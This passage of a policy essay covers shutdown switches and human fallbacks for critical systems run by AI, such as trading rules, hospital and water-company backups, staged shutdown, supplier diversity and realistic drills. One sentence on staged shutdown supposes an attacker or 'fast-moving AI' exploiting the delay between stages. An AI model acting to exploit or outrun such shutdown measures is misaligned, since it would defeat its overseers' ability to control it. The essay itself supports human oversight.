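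A rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010 already required Knight to have limits that should have blocked the orders. Brokers with direct access to a market must have automatic controls against erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Knight paid $12 million in 2013 to settle the first case under the rule. American exchanges also offer kill switches that cancel a firm's orders and block new ones, but the federal rule does not prescribe a particular switch.

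The European Union's rules are more explicit. Since January 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm has had to be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately on every market it uses, and the markets must be able to cancel them too. The firm must also plan how to manage its remaining orders and positions after a shutdown, and test its plans every year. These plans matter because a kill switch can't undo completed trades. Knight was left holding billions of dollars' worth of shares it had never meant to buy, and had to sell them at a loss.

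For the market as a whole, a halt is a safe state. People still own their shares while trading is suspended, and the companies behind them go on working. Markets also close every night and every weekend, so everyone already plans for closures. American trading stops automatically for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7 percent in a day, as it did four times in March 2020. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the stock exchanges stayed closed for four trading days. A closure of several months would harm people who needed to sell, but an outage of at least a few days is tolerable.

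If a hospital's software stops, its patients still need treatment and new ones arrive. Managers can reduce the work by cancelling routine operations and sending ambulances elsewhere, but staff must still treat the people already in the building. Lawmakers who modelled rules for medical AI on the trading rules would therefore have a good way to switch the system off, but no safe state for the hospital once it was off. They would also have to make sure that people could take over the wards within minutes or hours.

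### The measures and their costs

People can meet the takeover-time condition by preparing the fallback better or by making the work able to wait longer. Larger water tanks and medicine stocks allow a longer wait, but they need more storage space and some of the stock spoils. Most other measures improve the fallback or limit how much it would have to do.

**Practising manual operation** shortens the time people need to take over. WaterISAC's *CISA Fact Sheet* lists it among American agencies' five basic protections for industrial equipment. Pilots lose their thinking skills sooner than their manual skills, so practice has to include working out what is wrong as well as operating the controls.

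The main drawback of practising without the machines is worse work on practice days. The hypothetical hospital laboratory loses £400 an hour while it works on paper, so an eight-hour practice day once a month would cost £38,400 a year. If practice cuts the time needed to set up the paper system from six hours to three, it saves £4,800 in a day-long outage, so the laboratory would need eight such outages a year to recover the money. The main reason to practise is that a six-hour setup would harm patients.

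In medicine, working without AI to maintain skills may harm some patients. If AI raises the rate at which doctors find growths in colonoscopies by about eight percentage points, a clinic that did one examination in ten without AI would find growths in about eight fewer patients per thousand. The clinic could avoid much of this harm by running the AI silently during those examinations and having it report, before each one ended, anything the doctor had missed. That would take longer, and the doctor might be less careful knowing that the AI was running.

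**Planned disconnection tests** uncover problems that nobody thought to practise for. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) recommends periodically isolating all vital systems together, because testing one alone may miss its links to the others. It also advises operators to keep a paper copy of the isolation plan. These tests interrupt work, and some are dangerous. Netflix has long used a program to switch off its servers at random during working hours, which is reasonable because an interrupted film doesn't endanger anyone. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl happened during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. A water company would be wise to start with one district on a mild night, and disconnect everything together only after smaller tests have gone well.

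**Partial and staged shutdown** lets people give up only as much of a system as they need to. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a fictional electricity company with a five-step plan:

1. Block staff who connect to the control systems from home.
2. Block remote access from the company's own offices.
3. Cut all links between the office and control networks.
4. Cut the less important links between control networks.
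5. Isolate the control systems completely.

The company decides beforehand what would trigger each step. People could treat an AI similarly, first removing its power to act but letting it give advice, then withdrawing it from the riskiest tasks, and only then switching it off.

Staged shutdown is expensive mainly because engineers have to build the system in separable parts. An electricity company that wants to isolate its controls can't share storage, backups or login systems between its control rooms and its offices. Isolation creates risks too, since isolated computers miss security updates and staff may bring in infected memory sticks. Stages also take time, so operators must be free to go straight to the last one if an attacker or a fast-moving AI would use the delay.

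**Using several independent suppliers** lets an organisation drop one of them, as the Pentagon concluded after relying on a single model. The second supplier helps in an emergency only if it already does some of the work. With an unused contract, the organisation wouldn't have to negotiate a new one, but it would still have to test the model, connect it to its data and train its staff. Using both suppliers all the time means paying for two sets of approvals and avoiding features that only one of them offers. If the second model is 5 percent worse and does a fifth of the work, overall quality also falls by 1 percent.

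**Limits on what people delegate** keep people in charge of the decisions that would be hardest to take back from a machine. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, concluded that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in systems that control physical equipment. To keep operators' skills from fading, the agencies suggested teaching operators to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

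The takeover-time condition suggests more generally that nobody should hand over a decision until a test has shown that people could take it back in time. Until then, people go without whatever the machine would have done better. If it would have saved lives, each month spent preparing a fallback can mean more deaths. People can sometimes keep much of the benefit by dividing the task. For example, a grid operator could let AI forecast demand while engineers write the rules for which districts lose power in a shortage.

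**Published takeover times** would let customers and regulators see whether an organisation meets the condition. Each organisation would state how long its fallback took to start in the latest test, the date of that test, and how long the work can safely stop. British banks already do part of this. Since March 2025 they have had to show that they can keep disruption to each important service within a limit they set themselves, even in severe but plausible circumstances, though they don't have to publish the limits. Publishing the figures costs little, but attackers could use them to find the hospital or water company that would suffer most. A regulator could hold the exact figures and publish only whether each organisation had passed.

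### Rivals that skip the fallback

Firms that keep a fallback have higher costs than firms that don't, and competition may drive the careful ones to give it up. Suppose the water company's fourth crew costs £150,000 a year and its software fails suddenly once in 20 years. Without the crew, each failure would cut off the town's water and cost the town £10 million, of which the company would have to pay £1 million in compensation. On average, the crew saves the town £500,000 a year, well over what it costs, but it saves the company only £50,000, so a company that looks only at its own accounts will get rid of it.

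According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge counted competition among the obstacles to controlling technology because rivals concentrate on improving the same technology and stop exploring alternatives. The usual remedy is to require every firm to have a fallback or to make each firm pay for the full loss. Voluntary guidance may also have some effect. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the American guidance, although it is not binding, to come up in insurance disputes and lawsuits after an incident (*CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, 2026). An operator that ignored the guidance might then have to explain why.

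A common rule works well for water companies and hospitals, which mostly serve their own region. It is harder to apply to a software company or a manufacturer whose rivals abroad don't have to follow it. A government could require the same tests from anyone who sells to its hospitals and utilities, wherever the seller is based, but it could not protect its exporters in other markets.

### Drills that become rituals

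An organisation can hold regular drills and still be unprepared. If everyone knows the date, the manager can schedule the best staff, choose a quiet day and end the exercise once people have found the paper forms. The organisation then gets a certificate without learning how long its staff could keep working without the machine. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had practised stalls, but in exercises where they expected them.

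Inspectors can make it harder for managers to stage an easy drill by choosing the date and shift themselves, and by leaving the machine off until staff have done some real work without it. They should record how long staff need to take over, since knowing that this time has grown from four hours to six is more useful than knowing that they passed again. They should not punish every bad result, because a manager who expects to lose her job over a failed drill will arrange an easy one.

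Even a drill that exposes real faults achieves little if nobody corrects them. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana rehearsed their response to a fictional Hurricane Pam that flooded New Orleans. The exercise revealed many of the problems that Hurricane Katrina caused 13 months later, but officials had not finished acting on the findings by then. A drill therefore needs a budget that covers repairs as well as the exercise itself, and a date for the next test.

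### Suppliers that fail together

An organisation with contracts for two AI models may lose both at once if they depend on the same data centre or network company. Suppose each model is unavailable for ten hours a year. If the failures are unrelated, both models will be down together for an average of only about 41 seconds a year. If two of each model's ten hours come from a fault at a network company they share, both will be down together for at least two hours, more than 170 times as long.

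The Cloudflare fault that made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable at the same time was a failure of this kind. Sienicki and Sienicki warn more broadly that failures may become correlated when essential institutions share models, infrastructure or ways of making decisions. Two models may also share blind spots, in which case a hospital that switched from one to the other would notice no improvement.

Buyers can reduce the risk by asking suppliers which companies they depend on and choosing two suppliers that share few of those dependencies. They can also keep an open-weight model on their own computers, which would work without an internet connection but would probably be less capable and need its own technicians. Neither measure protects against a flaw that every AI model has, so buyers also need a fallback that isn't an AI model, such as trained people or a simple program that follows fixed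 rules.

### Work that nobody can take over

Some tasks are beyond people without machines, however much they practise. Nobody could have flown the X-29 without its computers, and no group of clerks could check every card payment for fraud while the customers waited. Other tasks have grown too large for the people who once did them, much as Butler argued that England's population had grown too large to live without steam. The condition still applies to such tasks, but meeting it requires something other than a person doing the same job.

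Designers could provide a simpler backup machine that people understand, like the analogue computers on the X-29. A bank could keep a short list of fixed rules for spotting fraud and use it whenever the AI was off, so that payments would continue. A company whose AI writes its control software could keep the last version that its engineers had read and tested, but it would have to check from time to time that this version still worked with the current equipment.

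People who take over from a machine can also do only part of its work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises operators to identify their critical customers, such as lifeline services and military sites, and set a target for what those customers need, in megawatts or gallons a day. The fallback then has to meet only that target. A water company that could not supply a whole city by hand might still supply its hospitals and fill tankers for everyone else. This makes a human fallback possible for many systems that seem to have none, but officials must decide beforehand who will lose service, and those people have good reason to object.

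There may still be a few tasks that no person or simpler machine could do, and that can't be scaled down or stopped safely. The only protection then is a backup that is as capable as the original and does not share its faults. The X-29's engineers could provide one because the computers had a narrow job and each flight lasted only about an hour. Nobody yet knows how to build such a backup for a general-purpose AI. Until somebody does, a city should not let its water supply reach the point where only such an AI can run it.
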